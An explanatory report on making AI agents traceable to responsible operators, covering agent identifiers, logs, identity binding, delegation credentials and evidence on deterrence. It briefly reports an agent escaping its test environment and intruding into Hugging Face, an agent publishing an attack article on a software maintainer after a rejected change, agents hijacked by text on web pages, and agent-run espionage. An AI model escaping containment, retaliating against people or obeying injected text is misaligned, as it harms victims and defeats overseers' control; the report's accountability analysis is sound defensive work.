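# Tracing AI agents to the people responsible for them: identity, registration and action logs

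## Who stands behind an AI agent, and what traces it leaves

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as web browsers, payment services or program code. For example, a system that compares trains, buys a ticket and puts the trip in its user's calendar is an agent, while a chatbot that only answers a question about train times is not. People and companies use agents to shop, write software and answer customers, and some use them to defraud people or break into computers. The websites, banks and people that an agent deals with often cannot tell whom it works for, because it reaches them through the same accounts, web requests and messages that a human would use.

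Researchers define AI agents in different ways. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), a white paper that OpenAI published in December 2023, treats being agentic as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic if it pursues harder goals, works in more complex surroundings, adapts better and needs less supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) needed criteria that a product could pass or fail. These included making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and being able to change things on a computer as well as read them. Thirty of the 95 candidates qualified, and nearly all of them run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. This matters for tracing because it leaves a few companies with records of many agents' work.

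One product may run in thousands of copies at once. Each copy, working on one task for one operator, is an agent instance. An instance can start more copies of itself or use other companies' agents.

### The parties, and what each can see

Suppose the owner of a kitchenware shop subscribes to a purchasing agent and tells it to restock preserving jars for the autumn. The agent works out how many jars the shop needs, then delegates finding suppliers and placing orders to a second agent, run by another company. The next morning a glass supplier finds 3,000 orders in its web shop, under buyer names that turn out to be invented. Nobody is going to pay for the orders, and the supplier's staff have already packed some of them.

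The shop owner is the *operator*, the person or organisation that sets an agent to work and on whose account it runs. The company that sells her the purchasing agent is the *agent provider*. It has no model of its own, so it sends each step of the agent's reasoning to a *model vendor*, which hosts the underlying AI model and logs each call against an account. The supplier is a *relying party*, meaning any website, bank, platform or person that deals with an agent and may ask who is behind it. Here the supplier is also the victim, but the victim is often someone else. For example, a person whose stolen card details an agent uses in a web shop never deals with the agent. One company can hold several roles, as OpenAI does when it runs ChatGPT Agent on its own model.

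| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (the shop owner) | Her instructions, and as much of the agent's activity as the product displays | The second agent's work |
| Agent provider | Her customer account; the agent's inputs and outputs, including the message to the second agent | What the second agent did afterwards |
| Second agent's provider | The request it received and the orders its agent placed | The person who set the first agent to work |
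| Model vendor | The content of each model call, with its time, session and account | Orders, emails and other acts outside its own service |
| Relying party and victim (the supplier) | The orders, the buyer names, the network addresses | The vendor, the session and the operator |

The supplier can see what happened but not whose account was used, while the vendor holds the account but doesn't know that anything happened. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues (2026) attribute the whole difficulty to this split. They argue that agents are no more anonymous than people, and that investigators with enough time and legal powers can trace the person responsible in a single case. But investigators cannot repeat that work for every incident as fast as agents cause them.

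Their example is a 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct it. Meanwhile, OpenAI had noticed odd activity in one of its evaluations, where an agent had escaped its closed test environment. Nobody knew whose agent it was until the two companies connected their investigations. Both had security staff and detailed logs, and a glass supplier would find it much harder to trace an agent.

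The vendor's records may also not identify the operator. If the agent provider calls the model under its own account, the vendor's log identifies only the provider, and the provider's customer records are needed to identify the shop owner. She may not have the records to make this connection herself. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 products they studied gave users a detailed trace of the agent's actions, while 12 offered no usage monitoring beyond, at most, a notice that the user had hit a limit.

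### Which agent, for whom, and what it did

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, calls for a reliable way to find out "which agent did what, on whose behalf", and what it had permission to do. Answering one of these questions seldom answers the others. Permission becomes harder to establish with every *delegation*, the grant of limited authority from a person to an agent or from one agent to another. The shop owner authorised a purchase of jars, but it is less clear whether she authorised a second agent to buy them.

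After a code change from an AI agent named MJ Rathbun was rejected, the agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, who maintains Matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. The article was public and Shambaugh knew which agent had written it, but he did not know who ran the agent. The Decoder reported in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* that the operator came forward in mid-February 2026, but only anonymously, and described the affair as a "social experiment". According to Shambaugh's own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the operator had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and had switched between models from several vendors, so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

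A name in a log can also mislead. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical break-in where the records show that an agent identified itself as a particular build of Claude, Anthropic's model. The name points to Anthropic, but the wrongdoer may be a single user somewhere in the United States.

Even inside one organisation, the link from an agent to a person can fail. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "principal attribution failure" for cases in which investigators have found the agent at fault but cannot tell who is responsible for it. This can happen when several people share the account the agent acts through, when the agent serves several people and nobody records who set which task, or when the company's identity system has no entry connecting the agent to a responsible person. According to the paper, mature standards can close these gaps. That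 would help a firm track its own agents, but it would help the supplier less, because the supplier is outside the firm and sees only web traffic.

That traffic reveals little. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 products disclosed by default that an AI was at work. Seven products published stable identifying strings and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its web requests, and such a signature identifies the product but not the customer.

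### Attributability, auditability and accountability

An act is *attributable* when somebody can trace it to the agent's operator. A system is *auditable*, as *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines the term, when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to establish whether it kept to the rules and who was responsible. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens describes *accountability* as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or an employer. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

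Security engineers use "accountability" more narrowly. One definition in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the property that an entity's actions "may be traced uniquely to that entity". This is the same as attributability, so a company that buys an agent system that is "accountable" in this sense gets only tracing.

Even if the police trace the 3,000 orders to the shop owner, nobody can tell from surviving records of the orders alone whether she approved them, the purchasing agent asked for them, or text on a web page redirected the second agent. Nian and colleagues describe such a case, in which the log shows the second agent's call to an outside service but not that another agent had set the task. They also prove that if a rule depends on a fact, such as prior approval, and the log has no field for it, no number of other entries can establish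 whether the agent broke the rule.

Even if investigators have perfect logs and the shop owner's name, she may be bankrupt or live where no court will act on the supplier's complaint. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) stresses that monitoring an agent does not by itself assign legal responsibility. It defines accountability as a reliable way to trace an act to a specific legal person, available only through due process. That definition gives engineers a useful target, but it covers only finding the person, and the questioning Bovens has in mind happens after that.

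Nian and colleagues go further and hold that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This may be too strong as a claim about who pays. If the law made operators liable for whatever their agents did, the supplier would need to prove only that the orders came from the shop owner's agent. But if several companies contributed to the orders, it is hard to see how anyone could determine without records which of them was at fault.

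### The business-registration proposal

Shavit and colleagues proposed attributability in 2023 as one of seven practices. An operator's precautions won't prevent harms the operator intends, such as when a criminal runs an agent to scam people. A good chance of being found out might still deter such a person, depending on the odds and the stakes. They suggested giving each agent instance a unique identifier, "similar to business registrations", that holds information about the person behind the agent. The identifier might also refer to the underlying model, any certificates the model had earned, or the data centre and chip on which the agent runs, so that someone could switch the agent off.

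The identifier would stay optional in most uses. But where private data or money is at stake, a third party could require it before the interaction starts, to be sure that a human can be held responsible for what the agent does. The glass supplier could let any agent browse its catalogue and ask for an identifier only at checkout.

Shavit and colleagues acknowledged that criminals have strong incentives to spoof such a system by presenting a false identity or somebody else's, as they already do with identity checks at banks. Compulsory identification could also turn into surveillance of how people use AI, so the researchers would allow anonymity in many circumstances. Some victims can't ask an agent to identify itself because they never encounter it. For example, an agent might help a hacker develop an attack without ever interacting with the owner of the target computer. The researchers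 conceded that such cases may need another approach.

The comparison with businesses is also imperfect because a company usually lasts for years, while an agent instance may exist for a few minutes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that lasting credentials are impractical for agents that exist so briefly. Shavit and colleagues left open how anyone would verify the identifiers. More than two years later, official work on that question was still at an early stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out NIST's plans in a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

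### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, January 2024) discusses identifiers alongside two other measures. It defines identifiers more loosely than the OpenAI paper does. An identifier may point to a particular instance or indicate only that some agent is involved. The designer has to decide which of the agent's outputs carry the identifier and who can read it. For example, a purchase may need an identifier even if a search query does not.

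Real-time monitoring automatically checks an agent's actions as they happen. It doesn't have to store anything, but it catches only what software can recognise immediately, such as a breach of a spending cap or a suspicious burst of activity. A monitor at the second agent's provider might well have stopped the orders after the first fifty. Activity logs are used to investigate afterwards. Both the company that runs the agent and the services the agent uses can keep them, in as much detail as the risk warrants. Because some harms surface late, the logs may have to be kept long after the agent has stopped running.

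All this works best when a company runs the agent as a service, since the agent's inputs and outputs already pass through the company's systems. For agents that people run themselves, Chan and colleagues look to the firms that rent out computing power and to the services that agents use, which could turn away agents without an identifier. They worry that if agents do people's errands, a record of the agent comes close to a record of the person, and that so few firms dominate cloud computing that monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. They therefore suggest restricting who may see which records and in how much detail, and they do not call for immediate adoption.

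### Hashes, signatures and certificate authorities

An identifier or a log is of little use to a stranger who cannot check it. Most methods of checking rely on a few cryptographic tools.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits, and the same file always gives the same string. Changing one digit in an order produces a completely different hash, and as far as anyone knows, it is infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash. A supplier who stores an order's hash somewhere safe can therefore detect any later change to the order. But anyone can compute a hash, so it does not show who wrote the order.

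A *digital signature* relies on two matching keys held by the signer, one private and one public. Software computes the hash of a message and combines it with the private key to produce the signature, which anyone with the public key can check against the message. According to NIST, a third party can then verify that the data originated from an entity "in possession of the private key". The signature proves only possession, because a thief who copies the key can produce equally valid signatures.

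The glass supplier still needs to know whose key it is. A *certificate authority* is an organisation that checks a claim to a public key and then signs a certificate, a statement that ties the key to a name. Web browsers come with a list of authorities they accept, which lets them confirm that they have reached the right website. Chan and colleagues point to the non-profit authority Let's Encrypt as a possible model for agents, because it issues certificates automatically and free of charge. It can do so because it checks only that the applicant controls a web address, not who the applicant is. With such a certificate, the supplier would know only that the orders came from whoever controls a certain address. Tracing them to the shop owner also requires an *identity binding*, a link between the agent's identifier and a legal person.

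## When being traceable deters misuse

Operators who know that others can trace their agents may decide not to misuse them. Whether this *deterrence* works depends on what an operator stands to gain and lose. Suppose a man considers running an agent that defrauds web shops. He expects to gain $10,000, while a conviction would cost him $100,000 in fines, repayments and lost income. On average, the fraud is profitable if the gain exceeds the cost of a conviction times its probability, which here means a probability below 10%.

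He loses nothing unless four things happen. Somebody has to notice the harm. An investigator has to tie the agent's acts to an account, such as one at the model vendor, and then tie the account to a real person. After that, a court or some other authority has to impose the sanction. Each of these links has a probability, given that the links before it have held, and the chance of a sanction is the product of all four. Misuse therefore pays if

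gain > P(noticed) × P(account) × P(person) × P(sanction) × size of the sanction.

The table works this out for the fraudster, with invented numbers.

| Situation | Harm noticed | Acts tied to an account | Account tied to a person | Sanction follows | Overall chance | Expected sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tracing | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6% | $6,000 |
| Better tracing to accounts | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 18% | $18,000 |
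| Better tracing, but a false name on the account | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.72% | $720 |
| Better tracing, but an operator whom courts hardly reach | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.72% | $720 |

With weak tracing, the fraudster faces an expected sanction of $6,000 and still profits. If investigators can find the account nine times out of ten instead of three, the expected sanction rises to $18,000 and the fraud no longer pays. But if a false name on the account cuts the chance of getting from the account to the person to 2%, the expected sanction is only $2,000, even if every other link is certain to hold. Because the chances multiply, a designer usually gains most by improving the weakest link. Raising the chance of finding the account from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the overall chance from 6% to 8%, while raising the chance of noticing the fraud from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it only to 6.75%.

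Averages can mislead here. Suppose half of all fraudsters use accounts in their own names and the other half use accounts that lead to nobody. The average chance of getting from account to person is still 0.5. But even with weak tracing, those who use their own names face a 12% chance of being caught and an expected sanction of $12,000, so they are already deterred. The others face no risk however well investigators trace the account, so better tracing to accounts would deter no additional fraudsters. Anyone estimating these probabilities should therefore do so separately for different kinds of operator.

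### Certainty and severity

The economist Gary Becker gave this reasoning its standard form in an essay first published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. He writes the expected utility as

EU = p U(Y − f) + (1 − p) U(Y),

where p is the chance of conviction, Y the income from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money, and U the value the person places on a given income. Y includes benefits other than money, such as the satisfaction of harming an enemy. Since the offender compares the offence with the alternatives, the $10,000 in the example should really be what the fraudster gains over and above what he could earn honestly.

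Tripling the penalty raises the expected sanction as much as tripling the chance does. At a chance of 6%, tripling the penalty to $300,000 also produces an expected sanction of $18,000. Becker showed that a person who is indifferent to risk would respond equally to both changes, and that only someone who likes risk would respond more to the chance. Police and courts cost money, but raising a fine costs very little. If offenders didn't like risk, the cheapest policy would be to convict hardly anyone and punish those few extremely harshly. An agent provider might be tempted to do something similar by putting a large penalty in its terms of use and spending little on tracing.

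Research on crime gives little support to such a policy. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarizes a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, says that even draconian punishment deters little if criminals think they are unlikely to be caught. Nagin's later review, *Deterrence* (2017), picks out five studies of the threat of prison that he finds convincing. Three found no deterrent effect from harsher punishment. In Florida, for example, offending did not fall measurably when young people turned 18 and came under the much harsher adult courts. A fourth found arrest rates about 20% lower among Californians whose next serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison, but the cost of such sentences probably far exceeded the benefit.

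The evidence on policing is stronger. In a randomised experiment that Nagin describes, police roughly doubled their patrols at some crime hot spots, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13% compared with other hot spots. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, conclude that crime responds to policing and to good legal jobs but much less to the severity of punishment, although they call the evidence for deterrence as a whole mixed.

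Nagin also breaks the chance of punishment into a product of conditional probabilities, much as the calculation above does, and notes that nearly all the evidence concerns the chance of apprehension. That evidence supports efforts to identify offenders, but there is little evidence on whether punishing more of those already identified would deter anyone. The chance of apprehension may deter people partly because an arrest has consequences of its own, such as the disapproval of friends and family or the loss of a job. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software maintainer, came forward only anonymously, which suggests that people can care about having their name attached to an agent's conduct even when no court is involved.

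These findings may not carry over to agents. The police in the hot-spot experiment deterred crime largely by being there before it happened. Nagin finds only limited evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters others, and he doubts that better investigations have raised the risk of apprehension much. Tracing an agent after an incident is the same kind of investigative work. The policing evidence better supports checks that an operator meets before acting, such as a web shop asking for an agent identifier at checkout. Even this comparison is loose, because most of the research concerns street crime. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply but fraud was less affected.

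Deterrence also depends on how likely people think they are to be punished. According to *Arrested Development*, several studies have looked for a connection between the actual risk of punishment and the risk people think they face, and none has found one. Improving a vendor's logs may deter little misuse if operators don't know the logs exist. A vendor that wants to deter misuse should at least tell customers at sign-up that it records their agents' model calls and can trace those calls to an account.

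Researchers disagree about how much the speed of punishment matters for deterrence. A review from the research company NSI (2024) ranks speed behind likelihood and ahead of severity. Nagin points out that few studies have measured speed and that its effect is ambiguous even in theory, since some people would rather get a punishment over with. The question matters for AI agents because a vendor can close an account long before a court could hear the case.

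### A DNA register as a test of identification

A change in Danish law gives unusually direct evidence of what happens when traces become easier to connect to people. Until 2005, the police could add suspects to the national DNA register only for a few very serious crimes, and only if the DNA was essential to the investigation. A reform then opened the register to anyone charged with an offence carrying a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. The share of charged people added to it rose from 4% in May 2005 to almost 40% in October.

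*The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021) compares people charged before the reform with similar people charged after it. It estimates that DNA registration reduced the share of people who reoffended within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%. The effect lasted at least three years and was larger among first-time offenders.

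The register could reduce recorded crime by deterring people from offending, but it also helped the police catch those who did, which would raise recorded crime even if people committed no more offences. To separate the effects, Anker and colleagues looked at charges that the police had filed too soon after an offence for a DNA match to have contributed, which should reflect deterrence alone. They calculated that a 1% increase in the chance of detection reduced crime by about 2.7% over three years. This ratio applies to modest changes, not to a jump from 6% to 18%.

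The Danish result is encouraging for anyone who wants to link agents to people, but a DNA profile has two advantages over an account. The first is that people cannot replace their DNA, whereas a banned customer can often open another account. The second is that people almost certainly know when the police have taken their DNA, so the reform probably changed the perceived risk as well as the actual one. The reform also covered only people the police had already charged with a crime, who may respond differently from a first-time fraudster using an agent.

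### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea tried something closer to an identity requirement for agents. In 2005 it introduced a rule requiring users of election forums to verify their identities before posting. From July 2007 the rule covered all websites with more than 300,000 visitors a day, and in 2009 the threshold fell to 100,000, which raised the number of sites covered from 37 to 153. Users verified themselves with their national registration numbers but could still post under nicknames, so the rule changed what the authorities could find out but not what other readers saw. Online libel carried up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won, about $20,000.

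Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (2012) examines two political forums that the 2007 rule covered. Users of a large web portal wrote under nicknames, while a newspaper's forum already displayed real names. Cho and Kim counted posts that contained any of 34 swear words or 52 slanderous expressions, and compared the months before and after the rule with the same period a year earlier. The share of aggressive posts fell on the portal but not on the newspaper's forum, as one would expect if traceability made the difference. However, the improvement came mainly from frequent posters, while occasional posters hardly changed.

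Other results were less favourable. Poynter (2012), an American journalism institute, reported that a study by the Korean communications regulator found that malicious comments had fallen by only 0.9%. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) examined comments on 26 news sites during the general election campaign of April 2012. The rule was about to end, and some sites had already stopped verifying their users, which allowed a comparison with sites that still did. Abusive language was somewhat more common on the sites that still verified users. But the sites had chosen whether to keep verifying, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

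Cho and Kwon did find less abuse among people who chose to comment through a social media account, where acquaintances could see what they wrote. Perhaps the disapproval of acquaintances deters people more than a remote chance of prosecution, which would fit Nagin's point about the social costs of arrest. Or politer people may have been more willing to link their accounts.

The small effect of the Korean rule does not show that traceability has little effect in general. Cho and Kim mention that most large Korean sites had already verified identities at sign-up before 2007, so the rule changed little for many users. It also did nothing directly to strengthen a much weaker link in the calculation, the chance of prosecution once the police knew who had written a comment. The portal's political forum alone received about 28,000 posts a month, and most insulting posts probably never led to a case.

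The rule also had drawbacks. *인터넷 게시판 실명제의 효과에 대한 실증 연구* (2010), a Korean study of online bulletin boards, found fewer posts, comments and participants after the rule was introduced, and users deleted more of what they had written. Cho and Kim, however, found no sign that it discouraged people from taking part. Hackers also heavily attacked Korean sites, and Poynter suggests that they wanted the valuable identity data. A thief could use a stolen identity to verify an account in somebody else's name, which would weaken the link between accounts and people that the rule was meant to strengthen.

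People who wanted to write abusive comments also moved to foreign news sites that the rule didn't cover, according to Infopackets' *'Real Name Only' Policy Killed in South Korea*. In December 2011, the regulator announced that the rule would end, citing possible harm to free speech. The Constitutional Court overturned the law in August 2012. Cho and Kwon report that the court saw only a limited public benefit in it, since mobile messaging and social networks had given people other ways to communicate. According to *Freedom on the Net 2013*, the ruling also stopped most websites from collecting national registration numbers, although mobile providers still required them.

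A country that required identifiers for agents could run into similar problems. If the requirement covered only large domestic platforms, abusive operators might send their agents to other services, while everyone else handed over personal data that would attract thieves.

### Careless operators and unintended harm

Many incidents happen without anyone intending harm. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service with requests because its operator misconfigured it. Although the operator never weighed a gain against a sanction, she did decide how much effort to put into testing the agent and limiting what it could do, and the prospect of having to pay for damage could change that decision.

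Suppose testing and a limit on requests would cost her $500 and reduce the chance of a serious incident from 5% to 1%. If somebody traces an incident to her and she is liable, she pays $50,000. She has no reason to hide, so her account is in her real name and the link from account to person is certain. With the other numbers from the weak-tracing row, the chance that she has to pay after an incident is 12%. The precautions then save her $240 on average, less than they cost, so she might well skip them. Better tracing to accounts raises the chance to 36% and the saving to $720, which makes the precautions worth their price. The same improvement therefore makes this operator more careful, even though it deterred no additional fraudsters in the divided population above.

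Deterrence may be the better argument for making agents traceable. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that somebody always has a reason to take precautions. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, expect companies to adjust their use of agents to the liability they foresee. They warn that if the companies that deploy agents carry all the responsibility, they may adopt agents slowly and unevenly, and if platforms carry it, the platforms may restrict what agents can do. Where responsibility is unclear, some companies may put off using agents altogether, and victims may have no recourse.

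Knowing the risks does not seem to be enough to stop companies from using agents. Tang and Saadé cite a 2025 survey by SailPoint, which sells identity-security software. In it, 96% of technology professionals regarded agents as a growing security risk, and 98% of organizations planned to expand their use. The survey does not show how careful these companies were, but it suggests that for them the benefits easily outweigh a general sense of danger.

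Deterrence is less effective when an agent does something its operator could not reasonably have foreseen. Chocron and colleagues point out that over long tasks, agents may pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them. A threatened sanction might lead operators to run fewer such agents or supervise them more closely, but it does not help them identify which precaution they have missed. In cases like the Hugging Face intrusion, tracing is useful mainly because it shows whom to contact to stop the agent. Regardless of anyone's intent, the vendor can then warn the operator, slow the agent down or suspend the account.

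### Operators whom sanctions hardly reach

Some operators have little to lose. If the fraudster owns only $5,000, a $100,000 fine can take only $5,000 from him, so even if he were certain to be punished, he would lose less than the $10,000 he expects to gain. Prison would still be a threat, although Becker notes that people who would earn less outside generally lose less by being imprisoned. In one of the five studies in Nagin's review, a randomised trial with people who had not paid court-ordered fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. So a penalty need not be large to work on people who ignore fines. However, the courts in that trial already knew who owed the money, whereas it is usually hard to identify the person responsible for an agent.

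When an operator is abroad, investigators may need records from another country to identify the person behind an account, and help from its courts to punish them. If either kind of help is rarely available, the expected sanction falls sharply, as in the last two rows of the table. A vendor can still close the account without waiting for a court. Suppose closure costs the fraudster $2,000 in lost credit and work, and the vendor manages it in the 72% of cases in which someone notices the harm and finds the account. The expected loss is then $1,440. That won't stop a fraud worth $10,000, but it might deter spam that earns a few hundred dollars per account.

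Even exact identification may change little for state-backed operators. Tang and Saadé treat finding the culprit and acting against them as separate problems. They note that traditional approaches assume identification makes consequences possible, through courts, publicity or sanctions. A government that ordered an attack is unlikely to hand over the people who carried it out. The victim's government may be reluctant to act on evidence that is only probable, and if it does act, it risks escalating a conflict based on incomplete information.

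In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group had run an espionage campaign through Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The campaign had roughly thirty targets, according to Chocron and colleagues. Anthropic successfully traced the campaign to the accounts used and closed them. Criminologists would call this *incapacitation*, which prevents offences by taking away the means to commit them. It was not necessarily deterrence, because the group lost the use of those accounts whether or not it became less willing to spy.

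It is hard to say whether the closures deterred anything beyond that, because Anthropic would have seen no more of the group whether it had given up or switched to a competitor's model or one running on its own computers. The prospect of leaving records with an American vendor did not keep the group from using Claude Code in the first place. The publicity may have made other people more cautious, especially those without a government to protect them. But Chocron and colleagues also mention a lone operator who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies, despite presumably having much more to fear from the police than a state-sponsored group does.

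Such cases cannot show how often tracing deters misuse, because people who decide against an attack do not appear in incident reports. Nagin similarly argues that the share of reported crimes that end in an arrest is a poor measure of the risk offenders perceive, because it leaves out the opportunities they passed up as too risky.

### Measuring deterrence for AI agents

The leading proposals for tracing agents do not measure deterrence. Shavit and colleagues offer no data for their deterrence argument. Chocron and colleagues tested whether a vendor can find the session behind an agent's acts, but not whether operators behave better when they know the vendor can do this. Any figure for the deterrent effect for agents therefore comes from other fields, such as policing, DNA registers and online comments.

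A marketplace or vendor could get better evidence by introducing identity checks for some operators before others, ideally at random. The number of accounts caught would be a poor measure of misuse, because better tracing will expose more of it and the number could rise even while misuse falls. Anker and colleagues faced this problem in Denmark. Complaints from victims would be a better measure, as long as victims can report harm without first knowing whose agent caused it. The marketplace or vendor would also have to find out whether abusive operators had stopped or had merely moved to a competitor with weaker identity checks.

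## Linking an agent to an accountable person

In the deterrence calculation, a false name on the account protected the fraudster almost completely, no matter how well investigators could trace his agent to it. To hold an operator responsible, investigators need both an identifier that picks out the right agent and a reliable link from that identifier to a real person or company.

### What an agent identifier contains

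*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID made up of a unique string for one agent instance and a set of attributes, meaning any facts that could help others deal with that instance. Similarly, people can use the tail number of a particular Boeing 747 to look up its maintenance and incident history. For an agent, the string could be a code for the system followed by a code for the instance.

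Leave aside the second agent in the running example for a moment, and suppose that the shop owner's purchasing agent placed the 3,000 orders itself. On the same morning, a hotel uses the same product to buy drinking glasses from the same supplier, and pays for them. The two agents' IDs might contain these invented entries:

| Entry | Shop owner's agent | Hotel's agent | Use to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
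| Model | Model M, version 3 | Model M, version 3 | Spotting faults common to all agents that run on the model |
| Agent product | Purchaser 4 | Purchaser 4 | Setting rules for the product |
| Agent provider | Purchaser Ltd | Purchaser Ltd | Knowing who has the customer records |
| Certifications | Audited spending cap | Audited spending cap | Deciding whether to deal with the agent |
| Incident contact | Purchaser Ltd's emergency desk | Purchaser Ltd's emergency desk | Getting the agent stopped |
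| Operator | Customer reference 207 | Customer reference 655 | Claiming payment |
| Instance | 8841 | 8907 | Pointing the provider to the right log |

The first five entries are identical. If the orders came with only the model's name, the supplier could narrow its search to one provider's customers, but it could not tell the shop owner's unpaid orders from the hotel's. Refusing every agent that runs on Model M would also turn away the hotel and many other honest customers.

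An identifier for the operator's agent does separate them. But the shop owner may have one instance buying jars and another answering customers' emails. If text on a web page has hijacked only the first, blocking everything she runs needlessly stops the second too. The provider also needs the instance number to find out what happened.

Accounts and access keys don't fill this gap. *IDs for AI Systems* notes that a user account distinguishes one user's activity from another's, but not the activities of a single user's agents. An access key usually works at only one service, so it can't link an agent's activity at the glass supplier to its activity at other shops. If an agent states a product name in its web requests, an attacker can copy it.

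Providers also have to decide when an instance counts as new. Chan and colleagues propose issuing a new identifier for each new chat but keeping the old one when a user reloads a saved session, because earlier incidents may still be relevant. A user who wants a clean record can paste the old conversation into a new chat to get a new identifier.

A certificate might state which tools an agent can use, how much human oversight it has or whether it deletes confidential information, but somebody has to verify those claims. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, later TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checking. One study found that sites with TRUSTe's certification were less trustworthy than sites without it.

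### Binding the identifier to a person

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, identity binding means authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. Cars similarly have number plates and a registry so that they can be traced to a responsible person or company.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, work out how to do this with existing login technology. They build on OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without handing over their password, and on OpenID Connect, an extension that tells a website who is logging in. For the shop owner, the procedure would look like this:

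1. She logs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms to other websites who its users are. It issues a signed ID token with information about her.
2. She registers her purchasing agent with the identity provider. The agent provider's software could do this in the background when she sets the agent up. The agent gets a token of its own, which contains a unique identifier and possibly details of its abilities and limits.
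3. She signs a delegation token, which authorises the agent to act for her. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, so it fits only this person and this agent. It also sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a website can check whether she has withdrawn it.
4. The agent presents its credentials to the supplier's web shop. The shop's software verifies them and compares the order with her limits before accepting it.

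The supplier then knows that an AI agent placed the order for the shop owner with her permission. But the supplier can be no surer of who she is than the identity provider is. South and colleagues would accept a link to an email account, as many applications do, or to a stronger digital identity. If the shop owner signed up with a throwaway address, all three tokens could be genuine and still not identify her.

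Some agents have credentials that aren't linked to any person. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes this problem in the Model Context Protocol, a popular standard for connecting agents to tools. To make connecting easy, the protocol let any program register itself with a server and receive credentials without a link to a developer, company or other accountable party. This created many anonymous clients, with no records for tracing them to anyone responsible.

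Even a well-designed software identity may not reveal who operates an agent. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Okta and other firms, proposes giving each agent exactly one identifier and short-lived credentials tied to a cryptographic key. It rejects the long-lived access keys that many agents use today because anyone who copies such a key can use it and the key does not convey an identity. The design would help a company tell its own agents apart, but the company would still need a record of the delegation to learn which user an agent works for.

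Several parties may also share responsibility for one agent, such as the employee who runs it, the manager who reviews its actions and the company itself. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* would allow links to all of them. Agents that serve a whole team are harder to link. According to South, no popular protocol supports an agent that takes instructions from several users with different permissions.

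### Borrowed passwords and delegation credentials

The easiest way for the shop owner to let an agent buy things is to give it her password. The supplier's records then show only her. If she later denies placing an order, nobody can tell from those records whether she is lying, the agent acted without her knowledge, or a thief used her password.

In Estonia, people have long logged in under their own identities when they act for one another. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) gives the example of an accountant who files a company's taxes using rights that the company has granted her. The tax office knows that she is not the owner, what she may do and when her authority ends. When an agent does the same work through the owner's login, the tax office cannot tell the agent from the owner.

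A delegation credential gives the agent a position like the accountant's. It identifies both the person who granted the authority and the agent that uses it, and a website can record both. It can also contain limits. If the shop owner's credential allows her agent to spend $2,000 on jars before Friday, the web shop can refuse any order that would take the total above that amount, whatever has gone wrong inside the agent. If she had only typed the limit into her instructions, it would have worked only if the agent followed them.

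Turning a person's wishes into such limits is difficult because people give instructions in ordinary language, and "don't touch anything confidential" can mean different things in different folders. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the instruction into formal rules, which the user then reviews. They would mainly restrict which files, accounts and websites an agent can reach, because ordinary software can enforce those restrictions even after somebody has tricked the model.

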